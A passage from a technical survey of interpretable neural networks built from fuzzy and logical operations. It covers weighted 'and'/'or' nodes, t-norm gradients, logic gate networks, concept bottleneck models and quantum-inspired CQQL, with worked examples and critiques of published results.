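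With two rules, quoting both along with their shares answers this objection. The objection also matters little if the system picks the class of the strongest rule, as many classifiers do. It is much more serious if hundreds of rules contribute to an average, because no short list of them determines the result.

More recent work on neuro-fuzzy systems largely accepts that rules alone are not enough to explain what a network does. Khaled and colleagues write that the reasoning of Takagi-Sugeno systems built purely for performance is almost as opaque as that of black-box models. Hostetter and Chi still describe neuro-fuzzy networks as transparent, but they introduced their method for removing negligible rules because without it a reader could never completely dismiss any rule's effect.

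## What is gained and lost when a network is built from logical operations?

A network built from logical operations doesn't need to be translated into rules separately, because each of its nodes already computes an "and" or an "or". But these networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, and the rule that people read is often a rounded version of what the network computes. They can be as accurate as any other network and much easier to read when the right answer depends on a short combination of conditions, but their accuracy can fall sharply when it depends on counting or comparing quantities.

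### Weighted "and" and "or" nodes

Takagi-Sugeno systems average the conclusions of their rules, whereas the networks discussed here calculate mostly or entirely with "and", "or" and "not". *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks* (Innerebner, Bartl and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed to predict which news articles people will click. It uses the product t-norm for "and" and a + b − ab for "or".

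Each connection has a weight w from −1 to 1, and if the weight is negative, the node first negates the input. An "and" node then replaces each input a with "a or (1 − |w|)" and multiplies the results. An input with a weight of 1 stays unchanged, and one with a weight of 0 becomes 1, which doesn't change the product. An "or" node replaces a with |w| × a, so an input with a weight of 0 becomes 0, which doesn't change the result of an "or".

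Suppose that an "and" node has a weight of 0.9 for "the article is new", −0.8 for "many people have seen it" and 0.1 for "the reader subscribes". For a non-subscriber and an article where the first two statements have degrees 0.9 and 0.2, the node computes

- 0.9 or 0.1 = 0.91
- 0.8 or 0.2 = 0.84
- 0 or 0.9 = 0.9

and multiplies these to get 0.69. To read a rule off the node, one chooses a threshold, drops every connection with a smaller weight and treats the others as if their weights were 1 or −1. With a threshold of 0.55, this node means "the article is new and not many people have seen it".

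The real network has three hidden layers with 48, 32 and 16 nodes, and layers of "and" alternate with layers of "or". The extracted formula contained on average 175 logical operators with a threshold of 0.4, 91 with 0.5 and 27 with 0.6. Without a training penalty that discourages overlapping clauses, the formula had 2,475 operators at a threshold of 0.5, although the network's predictions were almost as good.

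Innerebner and colleagues published one formula, extracted with a threshold of 0.55, that joins six clauses with "and". Three of the clauses are always true, and two of the others are identical. What remains is that an article is relevant if

- it is at most a day old or belongs to a category called "page9", and
- it is not between 30 and 60 minutes old.

The always-true clauses may still affect the network's output. One of them includes "not 30 to 60 minutes old, or not more than a day old", which is true of every article because no article can be in both age ranges. But if both conditions have a weight of 0.9, a three-hour-old article satisfies both and gets 0.99, while a 45-minute-old article satisfies only one and gets 0.9. Rounding the weights to 1 removes this difference. It also turns a graded score into a yes or no, so the formula can't rank the articles that satisfy it.

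On data from a Danish newspaper, the logical network had a 69% chance of ranking a random clicked article above a random unclicked one. A decision tree with the same inputs had a 60% chance, and NRMS, an established neural recommender, had 55%. On Microsoft News data, which had fewer named features, the logical network and the tree each had a 58% chance, and NRMS had 65%. Innerebner and colleagues conclude that their method depends on how rich the supplied features are.

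### Which "and" can be trained?

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the weight changed slightly. The gradient has to pass back through every "and" and "or" between the output and the weight. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, worked out how each t-norm affects it.

| "And" of n inputs | Gradient for one input |
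|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 for the lowest input, 0 for all others |
| Product | The product of the other inputs |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if the inputs add up to more than n − 1, otherwise 0 |

If a network computes "and" as the minimum of its inputs, training corrects only one input at a time. With the product, it corrects all of them, but weakly if there are many. With ten inputs of 0.5, each gradient is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. The correction is also weakest when several inputs are low, which is when the "and" is furthest from true.

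The Łukasiewicz "and" gives every input a full-strength gradient if the inputs' shortfalls from 1 add up to less than 1, and otherwise gives none of them a gradient. With n inputs, this condition holds for 1/n! of the space of possible values. That is half the space for two inputs, a sixth for three, 1/120 for five and about one in 3.6 million for ten. The loan applicant with income 0.6, debt 0.4 and record 0.6 is in the flat part, where the score is 0 and stays 0 after any small change. If the bank should have approved this applicant, there would be no gradient for training to use to correct the mistake.

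Van Krieken and colleagues tested fuzzy operations by trying to make small formulas true, following the gradient from random starting values. For "(a and b) or (c and not a)", using the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" always succeeded, while the Łukasiewicz operations succeeded from 83.5% of the starting points. For "(a or b) and (not a or c)", however, the minimum and maximum succeeded from only 88.8%. Starting from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, for example, the search raises a to 0.5 and gets stuck, because raising a any further would make "not a" the smaller value.

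One remedy is to maximize the logarithm of a product. The gradient for an input x is then 1/x, whatever the other inputs are, so the lowest inputs get the strongest correction. But a logarithm is not a truth degree, so this works only for the outermost "and" of a formula. In a later thesis, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), van Krieken found many popular operators "highly unsuitable" for learning and resorted to combining operators from different t-norms. This makes formulas harder for readers to interpret, since familiar equivalences, such as the one between "not (p and q)" and "not p or not q", can fail.

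### Networks of logic gates

In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks Based on Fuzzy Łukasiewicz T-norm*, Nguy and Wasilewski (2025) tested the three t-norms in networks whose nodes have no weighted inputs. Each node receives two randomly chosen signals, a and b. Each of the 16 possible Boolean operations on two inputs, such as "a and b", "a or b" and "just a", has a fuzzy version. During training, the node outputs a weighted average of all 16 fuzzy versions and learns the weights. Afterwards it keeps only the operation with the highest weight.

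To avoid the flat regions of the Łukasiewicz operations, Nguy and Wasilewski also started some networks with a weight of 90% on the operation "just a", which passes a signal on unchanged. The table shows accuracy in percent, with results from the largest networks for the two image tasks.

| Network | MONK-2 | Income above $50,000 | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
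| Ordinary | 100 | 84.9 | 98.4 | 57.1 |
| Product gates | 78.2 | 84.8 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Minimum gates | 89.3 | 75.4 | 93.3 | 57.3 |
| Łukasiewicz gates | 56.9 | 82.6 | 95.1 | 53.5 |
| Łukasiewicz gates, "just a" start | 61.6 | 84.6 | 97.4 | 57.8 |

The special start nearly closed the gap to the product gates on income and digits. It did harm in some small networks, and on MONK-3, another of the robot problems, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 78.2%. (All the results for photographs are poor by current standards, since good image classifiers exceed 95%.)

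The gate networks are small and fast. For digits, the Łukasiewicz version with the special initialization needed 188 kilobytes and 79 microseconds per image, while the ordinary network needed 86 megabytes and 1,009 microseconds. The finished gates are all Boolean, so the t-norm affects only which gates training selects. Nguy and Wasilewski attribute the slight speed advantage of their Łukasiewicz networks to the many gates that only pass a signal on.

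Gate networks have been described as transparent because anyone can trace a signal through them. Anyone can do this for a single gate, but the digit network has 384,000 gates, and most of their inputs are the outputs of other gates.

Keeping only one operation per node can also change what the node does. In an example from the paper, a node gives a weight of 60% to "a and b" and 40% to "b and not a". If b is 1, the node outputs 0.6 when a is 1 and 0.4 when a is 0, so a makes little difference. Once only "a and b" remains, the output is 1 or 0 depending entirely on a.

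### From concepts to a truth table

Pixels and unnamed signals make poor variables for a rule, so concept-based designs use two networks. The first turns an image into truth degrees for concepts that people can name, such as "has a curved beak", and the second chooses a class using only these concepts.

*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) describes an influential early version. For each class, the second network measures its reliance on each concept by adding up the absolute values of the concept's outgoing weights. It then applies the exponential function to each total and divides by the largest result, so totals of 3, 2.8 and 1 give relevance scores of 1, 0.82 and 0.14. The network multiplies each concept's truth degree by its score before using it. A training penalty based on entropy, a measure of how evenly relevance is spread,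 pushes the network to rely on few concepts.

The extraction of a formula then takes four steps:

1. Drop every concept with a relevance score below 0.5.
2. Run the network on many examples, and round the remaining concepts and the output to 0 or 1, again cutting at 0.5. Each example gives one row of a truth table.
3. Turn each row with output 1 into a minterm, which joins all the remaining concepts with "and" and puts "not" before those that are 0.
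4. Join the minterms with "or", starting with those that cover the most examples, for as long as this improves accuracy on separate data.

Standard methods can then shorten the result. For example, "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" becomes "nose".

The table gives the 2021 results in percent. The researchers limited the height of the decision trees to keep their rules comparably short. Consistency measures how often the same concepts reappeared when the researchers trained the network on different parts of the data.

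| Task | Logic network | Decision tree | Ordinary network | Fidelity of the formulas | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery in intensive care | 79.1 | 77.5 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 28.8 |
| Is a country an electoral democracy? | 94.5 | 85.6 | 94.5 | 90.9 | 46.3 |
| Is a digit odd or even? | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Bird species | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.1 | 99.9 | 35.5 |

With the entropy penalty, the network was still about as accurate as an ordinary one on every task. But the formulas did not always match the network, and in intensive care the formula disagreed with it about roughly one patient in five. The high fidelity for birds is hard to interpret because each of the 200 species has its own formula. If one counts agreement separately for each species, a formula that is never true would agree with the network about 99.5% of the time.

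Barbiero and colleagues found their formulas far shorter than those from decision trees and rule lists. They assumed that laypeople can handle at most about nine terms, based on research into short-term memory rather than tests with these formulas. The low consistency is a separate problem because a doctor could get a short explanation that names different concepts each time the network is retrained.

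### How rounding loses the decision

The cut at 0.5 discards the difference between "slightly" and "very". Barbiero and colleagues mention that the pairs (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (0, 1). This does no harm if the network treats the two pairs alike, but the network may treat them differently.

With an approval threshold of 0.5, the loan neuron accepts the applicant with income 0.9, debt 0.2 and record 0.8 and rejects the one with income 0.6, debt 0.4 and record 0.6. After rounding to 0 or 1, both applicants have a high income, a long record and debt that is not high. Any Boolean formula over these three concepts therefore gives both the same answer, which differs from the neuron's output for one of them.

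If applicants are spread evenly over all possible inputs, one in eight satisfies "high income and long record and not high debt", but the neuron approves only one in 48. The neuron would therefore reject five out of six applicants that the formula approves. The formula's fidelity would still be about 90%, because both reject most applicants. The formula "reject everyone" would have an even higher fidelity of 98%.

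Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones when this happens. If the boundaries are in tenths, the loan rule becomes the 21 interval explanations found by abduction, joined with "or". This rule is exact for applicants whose degrees are also in tenths, but it needs 63 conditions to express a single addition.

### A different rule for each input

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner to solve a common problem with concept-based networks. Truth degrees alone often give low accuracy, so many designs add an embedding for each concept, a list of numbers that contains more information but has no clear meaning. The Deep Concept Reasoner keeps the truth degrees when it makes a prediction.

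In the Deep Concept Reasoner, two small networks take each concept's embedding as input. One determines whether the concept should appear plain or negated, and the other determines whether it is relevant. The resulting rule is applied only to the concepts' truth degrees, using the minimum as "and". For the class "banana", the rule might be "yellow and not round", with "soft" treated as irrelevant. For a fruit that is yellow to degree 0.9, round to degree 0.2 and soft to degree 0.8, the result is min(0.9, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8.

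Barbiero and colleagues reported up to 25% higher accuracy than earlier interpretable concept-based models. The rules also allow a simple search for counterfactuals by reversing the most relevant concept, then the next, until the prediction changes.

But the embeddings still influence the decision, because they determine the rule. Two fruits with identical truth degrees can get different rules and different classes, and neither rule explains why. To describe a whole class, the method rounds the individual rules to Boolean ones and joins them with "or", so it can lose the same distinctions as the 2021 network.

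Later designs have tried to recover accuracy. *CLMN* (2025) used a similar pair of networks to classify text and warned that a classifier using only the rules would perform badly, because the rules leave out much of the information in the text's features. *LogicCBMs* (2025) placed fuzzy logic gates on top of the concepts and reported better accuracy, and also better results when people corrected a concept by hand. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) allows several expressions per task and lets users choose which operators the final expressions may contain. This makes the trade-off explicit, since someone who finds a weighted sum easier to read than a long list of "and"s and "or"s can ask for one.

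### Keeping the weights in the formula

Rounding becomes unnecessary if the logic itself has weights. Riegel and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, define a weighted Łukasiewicz "and" as

σ(β − w1(1 − x1) − … − wn(1 − xn)),

where the weights are not negative and β is a bias. Each weight multiplies the shortfall of one condition. If β and all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary Łukasiewicz "and". With the inputs x1, ¬x2 and x3, it is the loan neuron. Doubling the weight of "not high debt" lowers the score of the applicant with income 0.9, debt 0.2 and record 0.8 from 0.5 to 1 − 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.3.

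According to *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (2020), the weights in a formula represent the relative influence of its parts. The paper gives a sound and complete set of axioms for logics with such weights, so a program can reason about the weighted formulas without rounding them. A reader still has to know the weights, because a condition with a weight of 0.2 can lower the result by only 0.2 even when it is completely false.

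*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) continues the opposite approach of forcing every weight to be −1, 0 or 1. It compares three ways of doing this on six datasets, with ten runs each. One method always produced whole-number weights, but its average accuracy was only 57% to 70%. Another reached 71% on MONK-3 and 57% on MONK-1. Both the ordinary network and the gate networks of Nguy and Wasilewski had reached 100% on MONK-1.

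Leandro counted only one extracted formula as fully exact. That formula, for MONK-3, is ¬(body shape ⊕ jacket color), where each name presumably stands for one particular shape or color, and its accuracy was 97.2%. The errors probably occur because the benchmark's true rule also accepts robots with a green jacket and a sword. Exactly 12 of the 432 robots, or 2.8%, qualify only in this way. Leandro instead attributes the errors to noisy labels.

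A formula for heart disease shows why truth degrees can be worth keeping. It gives a diagnosis of disease if neither of these statements is true:

- low blood pressure and a normal exercise ECG and no narrowed vessels
- high maximum heart rate and no narrowed vessels and no "type 4" chest pain

A patient might have a degree of 0.4 for high blood pressure, 0.4 for an abnormal ECG and 0.33 for narrowed vessels. These degrees add up to more than 1, so the first statement has degree 0. If the patient's maximum heart rate is high to degree 0.6 and there is no type 4 pain, the second statement has degree 0.27. The formula then gives 0.73, which means disease. With the Boolean formula, the inputs are first rounded to 0 or 1. The three mild warning signs that the graded formula adds up then all become 0, so the first statement is true and the patient is classified as healthy.

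This formula was right for 85% of the 61 test patients. This result is not typical, since all ten runs with the same training method in Leandro's main comparison had an accuracy of 60%.

### Which tasks lose accuracy

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison across tasks. Its network has one layer of "and" nodes, each of which is a rule, and one layer of "or" nodes, which join the rules for each class. As in the news network, "and" is the product and a negative weight negates the input. The size of a weight represents the probability that a condition belongs in the rule. Each node also has a bias to account for relevant facts missing from the data.

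Their rounding method is more careful than a fixed threshold. For each weight, starting with the largest in a layer, the program tries both 0 and the nearer of −1 and 1 and keeps whichever gives the smaller error on the training data. It then readjusts the numerical boundaries, such as "hemoglobin below 14.9", and removes conditions that don't help. This takes much longer than training the other models in the comparison.

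These were an optimized decision diagram (a generalization of a decision tree), a network called RRL, and XGBoost, which combines many trees and is not designed for people to read. RRL has similar "and" and "or" nodes but ends with a weighted sum of their results. The table gives F1 scores in percent, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Task | Neural Logic Network | Decision diagram | RRL | XGBoost |
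|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe: has × won? | 100 (8) | 83.9 (30) | 100 (314) | 99.9 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3 (9) | 97.9 (19) | 99.5 (462) | 99.3 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 (7) | 97.7 (3) | 98.9 (35) | 99.0 |
| Wine | 94.4 (29) | 95.9 (4) | 95.6 (39) | 98.2 |
| MONK-2 | 79.2 (19) | 66.7 (17) | 95.3 (101) | 87.9 |
| Income above $50,000 | 65.4 (69) | 60.5 (6) | 80.3 (2,855) | 70.5 |
| Balance scale | 53.8 (72) | 53.3 (23) | 78.8 (169) | 66.9 |

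In tic-tac-toe, the Neural Logic Network found exactly the eight winning lines. The task is the best case for a logical network, because the true rule is an "or" of eight short "and"s. RRL was just as accurate but needed about 39 times as many rules on average.

MONK-2 accepts a robot if exactly two of its six features have their first value. Expressing this with "and", "or" and "not" takes one rule for each of the 15 pairs of features, and the Neural Logic Network recovered only about half of them. Two neurons with the clipped ReLU σ are enough to express the same condition. If s is the number of features with their first value, σ(s − 1) − σ(s − 2) is 1 when s is 2 and 0 for every other count. Both neurons have Łukasiewicz formulas, but neither is a plain "and" or "or", so a network restricted to those operations cannot use them directly.

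The balance scale task is harder still, because the answer depends on whether weight times distance is greater on the left or the right. Perreault and colleagues note that their network could express this only by listing all 625 cases. RRL does better on such tasks because its last layer can add, but that layer makes its rules hard to interpret.

Rules that classify a dataset well may still be false outside it. After merging five networks, Perreault and colleagues found four rules that classified all 400 people in the kidney dataset correctly. One of them is "if the patient has diabetes, then the patient has chronic kidney disease", which is not true of people with diabetes in general. They warn that the dataset is small and present the rules as suggestions for experts. Because the rule is readable, a doctor can spot the problem immediately.

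In a test on network intrusions, the method needed 24 rules, while an older logical technique needed 37. Its F1 score was higher on the training data (99.7% against 95.9%) but lower on data that included new kinds of attack (81.4% against 84.8%). Training is random, so different runs can produce different rules with the same accuracy. One run on tic-tac-toe replaced the two diagonal lines of × with the condition that a diagonal contains no ○.

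### The dependence on labelled concepts

Tables of medical or financial data come with named columns, but images don't. The bird dataset used in the 2021 study has 11,788 pictures, each labelled with 312 attributes. Few datasets have so many labels, and Barbiero and colleagues acknowledged that computer vision may require additional annotation.

Fewer labels can be enough for simple concepts. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026), a network trained with 15% of the labels recognized size with 97.4% accuracy and color with 78.7%. Popper, a program that searches for logical rules, then found the correct rule for several simple tasks despite these errors. The other three rule-finding methods did poorly even with perfect concepts. A model can also produce the labels. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) retested the Deep Concept Reasoner with scores from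 CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. This saves the work of labelling, but the meaning of each concept then depends on another neural network.

Restricting a network to named concepts also tends to lower its accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how earlier designs added unnamed neurons to recover the lost accuracy, which let the network bypass its concepts. The paper's method instead trains the final layers to imitate an unrestricted network.

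Even without a bypass, a truth degree can carry information beyond the concept it names. If the score for "curved beak" is 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another, the final layers can learn to tell the species apart by this difference. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined this on the bird dataset. A reference model that used only what the concepts express reached about 37% accuracy, so a more accurate network must also use other information. Rounding scores to 0 or 1 removes such small differences, but it also discards degrees that a decision may legitimately depend on.

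Rounding doesn't help if the score responds to the wrong part of the picture. The audit hides one part of the bird, such as the beak, and checks whether the scores for that part change. If "curved beak" still scores high when the beak is hidden, a rule that mentions the beak gives the wrong reason, even if it matches the network exactly.

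## What does quantum-inspired logic add?

Quantum-inspired logic lets statements be true to a degree and still obey every law of Boolean logic, which no t-norm achieves. Ingo Schmitt, a database researcher at the Brandenburg University of Technology, has used it to turn small neural networks into weighted logical expressions. The calculations use elementary probability theory and run on ordinary computers.

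### Statements as subspaces

In 1936, Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic for statements about quantum systems. The state of a system is an arrow of length 1, and a statement about the system is a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The probability that a measurement confirms the statement is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the subspace. For an arrow at 30 degrees to a line, this probability is 0.75. "Not" is the subspace at right angles to the original, "and" is the intersection of two subspaces, and "or" is the smallest subspace that contains both.

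These operations can break Boolean laws. Let A and B be two lines in a plane, 45 degrees apart. "A or not A" is the whole plane, so "B and (A or not A)" is B. In Boolean logic this would equal "(B and A) or (B and not A)". But B meets A and "not A" only at the origin, so the second expression is always false. The law fails because the two projections don't commute, meaning that projecting onto A and then B gives a different result from the reverse order. Boolean laws hold among statements whose projections all commute.

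The full logic is useful when the data are quantum states. *Quantum-Logic Tsetlin Machines* (Bhatia, 2026) adapts a classifier that learns Boolean rules so that it learns rules about such states, with commuting statements inside each rule. In a simulation with four states of a pair of particles, the right statements gave perfect accuracy, while statements about ordinary bits gave about 50% because they cannot detect a difference in phase. Bhatia claims no quantum advantage, and proves that rules about ordinary bits reduce to Boolean ones. Loan applications and banknotes are not quantum states, and the methods for explaining networks that process them use only commuting statements.

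### The commuting query language

Schmitt's logic is the Commuting Quantum Query Language, or CQQL, which began as a language for database searches. Its expressions look like Boolean ones, but their attributes have values from 0 to 1. CQQL uses the Boolean laws to rewrite an expression as minterms (conjunctions of all the attributes, each plain or negated) joined by "or". It then multiplies the values within each minterm and adds the products.

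With a single attribute x, there are only two minterms, x and "not x". The expression "x and x" simplifies to x. The expression "x and not x" contains no minterm at all, so its value is 0. For x = 0.8, the logics compare as follows:

| Logic | "x and x" | "x and not x" |
|---|---|---|
| CQQL | 0.8 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.6 | 0 |

The minimum satisfies the first Boolean law and the Łukasiewicz "and" satisfies the second, but only CQQL satisfies both. The drawback is that the values of two statements no longer determine the value of their conjunction. If x and y are both 0.8, then "x and x" is 0.8 but "x and y" is 0.64, so one also has to know what the statements are about. Repeating a statement has no effect in CQQL, so repetition cannot express a threshold there, whereas in Łukasiewicz logic it can.

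Minterms connect to quantum logic because each one can serve as an axis. An object is then a vector whose squared coordinates are its minterm values, and an expression is the subspace spanned by the axes of its minterms. Projections onto these subspaces always commute.

### Is it more than probability?

The value of a CQQL expression is the probability that the Boolean expression is true if each attribute is independently "on" with a probability equal to its value. For the loan applicant with income 0.9, debt 0.2 and record 0.8, "high income and long record and not high debt" has the value 0.576, the same as with the product t-norm. *Logic interpretations of ANN partition cells* (Schmitt, 2024) explains the method using only probability theory.

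So the quantum vocabulary provides a geometric picture but no new numbers. In one respect CQQL is more restrictive than quantum logic, because it treats attributes as independent. Bhatia points out that the joint probability of several quantum statements is generally not the product of their separate probabilities, even if the statements commute. For example, two particles can be in a state where each gives 0 half the time and both give 0 together half the time. If they were independent, both would give 0 only a quarter of the time.

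The probabilistic interpretation also needs care because a truth degree is not a probability. Schmitt compares the attribute values to Zadeh's degrees of membership but still uses them as probabilities in the calculation.

### From a network to weighted minterms

Schmitt (2024), in *ANN-Partitionen und CQQL-Ausdrücke*, applied this logic to neural networks with one layer of ReLU nodes and a single output. The inputs of the network are minterm values instead of the attributes themselves. For an object with a1 = 0.8 and a2 = 0.1, they are

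- neither: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- only a2: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- only a1: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- both: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

and they always add up to 1.

Schmitt trains networks on these values from the start, but one can also convert an existing network with one ReLU layer if its attributes lie between 0 and 1. Each attribute is a sum of minterm values (a1 is 0.72 + 0.08), and a bias is a constant times the sum of all minterm values.

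As in Preto and Finger's translation, the ReLU nodes divide the inputs into regions where the network is linear. Schmitt calls these regions "partition cells". Within each cell, the output is a weighted sum of the minterm values. Because there is only one ReLU layer, each cell's weights are the sums of the weights contributed by the nodes active in it.

A weighted sum is not yet a logical expression, since a CQQL expression either contains a minterm or doesn't. Schmitt therefore rescales the weights and writes them as binary numbers. Each binary digit then defines one expression, made up of the minterms that have a 1 in that position. In an example from the second 2024 paper by Schmitt, the weights for "neither", "only b", "only a" and "both" are 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. Rounding them to 1, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.75 gives

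1 × (neither a nor b) + ½ × a + ¼ × b + ⅛ × (exactly one of a and b).

Rounding weights between 0 and 1 to the nearest multiple of 1/2^m changes the output by at most 1/2^(m+1), because the minterm values add up to 1. Each additional binary digit halves this bound.

### Shortening the result with blocks

A network with several cells and several digits per weight gives many expressions. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) reduces their number with Formal Concept Analysis, a theory of tables whose entries are either crossed or empty. The method reorders rows and columns to find rectangles of crosses that cannot be made larger. These rectangles are called "concepts" in the theory, but "blocks" is clearer here because they are not named properties.

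The three dimensions of Schmitt's table are the cells, the minterms and the binary digits. A block is a set of minterms that have the same digits in the same cells, so one expression can describe them all. The algorithm picks the block that contributes most to the weights, deletes its crosses, and repeats until no crosses are left.

In a small example with one cell, the weights for "neither", "only a2", "only a1" and "both" are −8, 3, 6 and 2. With two binary digits they become 0, 3, 3 and 2. The first block contains the two minterms with weight 3, and the second contains the remaining one. The cell then reads

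3 × (exactly one of a1 and a2) + 2 × (both).

The object with values 0.8 and 0.1 scores 3 × 0.74 + 2 × 0.08 = 2.38, and one with 0.5 and 0.6 scores 2.1. The rescaled threshold is 2.36, so the expressions classify both as the network did. However, the first object passes by only 0.02, so real applications need more digits.

Binary digits can make a simple neuron look complicated. The loan neuron, when it is on, adds up three favorable conditions: high income, low debt and a long record. For applicants whose values are all 0 or 1, its total before the ReLU is 1 if all three hold, 0 if two hold, −1 if one holds and −2 if none does. The method turns these weights into 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their binary digits give

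2 × (at least two conditions hold) + 1 × (an odd number of conditions hold) − 2,

where the −2 returns the result to the original scale. For the applicant with income 0.9, debt 0.2 and record 0.8, this is 2 × 0.928 + 0.644 − 2 = 0.5, which is exactly right. But no loan officer would give "an odd number of good points" as a reason, and the original sum was easier to read.

### Banknotes and blood donors

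The 2024 experiment used 1,220 banknotes, each described by four attributes computed from an image. A network with 16 inputs and three ReLU nodes classified every banknote correctly, though Schmitt had trained it on the same banknotes. The second ReLU node almost separated the two classes by itself, since it was on for all 610 authentic banknotes and for only one of the 610 others.

Schmitt therefore translated only the weights of this node. The first binary digit gives the expression "all four attributes are low", which classifies 78% of the banknotes correctly. Adding the second digit raises accuracy to 84%, and the third raises it to 98%. But the second and third expressions contain 11 and 8 minterms. Checking whether the node is on is simpler and classifies 99.9% correctly, but it doesn't explain the role of the attributes.

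With only two of the attributes, variance (v) and skewness (s), the result is much shorter:

1 × (both low) + ½ × (exactly one high).

This classifies 87% correctly, and Schmitt says it shows how v and s interact. But writing it out gives

(1 − v)(1 − s) + ½[v(1 − s) + (1 − v)s] = 1 − (v + s)/2,

so the products cancel and there is no interaction at all. The score is 1 minus the average of the two attributes. As with the loan neuron, the logical form suggests a relationship that the function doesn't contain.

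The harder 2026 experiment used data on 356 people, half of whom had donated blood, with four attributes: months since the last donation, number of donations, total blood donated and months since the first donation. A network with five ReLU nodes reached an accuracy of 74%. Only 12 of its 32 possible cells contained anyone, and five of those together contained 305 of the 356 people. With seven binary digits, the logical expressions together were as accurate as the network.

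Schmitt then selected four blocks that cover these five cells and concluded that they are enough to approximate the network's accuracy. Each block was 70% to 72% accurate on its own, but giving everyone in a cell the same answer can be nearly as accurate. In one cell, 23 of 33 people had donated, so calling everyone a donor would be right 23 times, while the block for that cell was right 24 times.

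The simplest block is a single minterm that combines a recent donation, many donations, a large amount of donated blood, and a short time since the first donation. Everyone it selected was a donor, but it identified only 9% of donors. Schmitt calls the trees for two of the other blocks hard to interpret and examines their individual paths instead.

This dataset also shows what can go wrong when attributes aren't independent. The total amount of blood depends almost entirely on the number of donations, yet seven of the nine minterms in one of the two difficult trees combine many donations with little blood, or few donations with much blood. If every donation is the same size, both attributes have the same value z after scaling, and the two contradictory combinations together get the value 2z(1 − z). This is highest at z = 0.5, so these minterms in effect identify people with a middling number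 of donations. The network can use this, but a reader who takes the tree literally will think it describes donors with the contradictory combinations, who don't exist.

### What limits the size

A network for n attributes needs 2^n inputs, so ten attributes need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. The 57 features of the Spambase emails would be impractical here, as they were for a full grid of fuzzy rules. Schmitt acknowledges that the number of attributes has to be small and lists more complex networks as future work.

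A network with l ReLU nodes can have up to 2^l cells, as with Preto and Finger's regions. This number is less of a problem in practice, because the training data cannot occupy more cells than there are training objects. But with many small cells, each expression would explain the decisions for only a few people.

The expansion is also wasteful for networks converted from ordinary attributes. Twenty weights and a bias completely describe a neuron with 20 attributes, while the minterm version has over a million weights and no additional information.

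### Quantum logic decision trees

*QLDT* (Schmitt, 2022) introduced the trees that display these expressions. They can also serve as classifiers without a neural network. A quantum logic decision tree looks like an ordinary decision tree, in which each node tests one attribute, but it follows every path for each object instead of just one. It multiplies the values along each path that ends in "yes" and adds up the products.

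For example, a tree for "a1 or a2" might test a2 first, return "yes" if it holds, and test a1 otherwise. With a1 = 0.8 and a2 = 0.1, the tree's value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If all values are 0 or 1, only one path has nonzero weight, and the tree works like an ordinary decision tree.

Following every path makes the trees harder to read. Stahl (2026), in *Visualizing Score Contributions in BBQ-Trees with Applications to Medical Screening Data*, studies a version that mixes graded conditions with ordinary ones such as "age at least 50". Even a tree with four levels has 15 questions, and Stahl expects non-experts to find it difficult without help. To make it easier to read, Stahl proposes coloring each branch by how much it contributes to a particular patient's score.

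The main example is a tree that screens toddlers for autism with 89.6% accuracy. The coloring makes one path stand out clearly. However, most attributes are yes-or-no questions, so nearly every branch contributes either 0 or 1 and the tree behaves like an ordinary one. A patient with many intermediate values would be a better test. On four standard medical datasets, accuracy ranged from 71% for diabetes to 92.5% for kidney disease, but Stahl gives no results for other classifiers on the same data.

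Such trees can be accurate and still give the wrong formula for the rule behind the data. In *Boolean Expression Approximation for Binary Classification Using BBQT*, Stahl used hidden trees to label artificial data and trained new trees on the labels. In one example, the new tree had the right logical structure but replaced the condition "C above 0.3" with a graded C, and its accuracy was 92%. Over 5,000 experiments, the deeper the hidden tree was, the less the new tree resembled it, even in the best cases, though accuracy remained adequate.

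### Adding feature attributions

Dhahbi and Schmitt (2026), in *Möbius-Shapley*, also observe that people without training in logic find the trees hard to understand, so they replace the tree with one number per attribute. The usual tool for this is SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the attributes. This requires treating some attributes as missing, but a minterm always contains all of them.

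Dhahbi and Schmitt avoid this by multiplying out the formula until no negations remain, and then dividing each product equally among its attributes. In their example, a cheese is good if exactly one of humidity (H) and temperature (T) is high. The formula becomes

H(1 − T) + (1 − H)T = H + T − 2HT.

For H = 0.7 and T = 0.3, the score is 0.58. Half of the last term, 0.21, goes to each attribute, so humidity gets 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 and temperature gets 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09. SHAP starts from an average of 0.45 and gives humidity 0.04 and temperature 0.09. Dhahbi and Schmitt say that SHAP compares a case with the average, while their method shows how the formula builds up the score.

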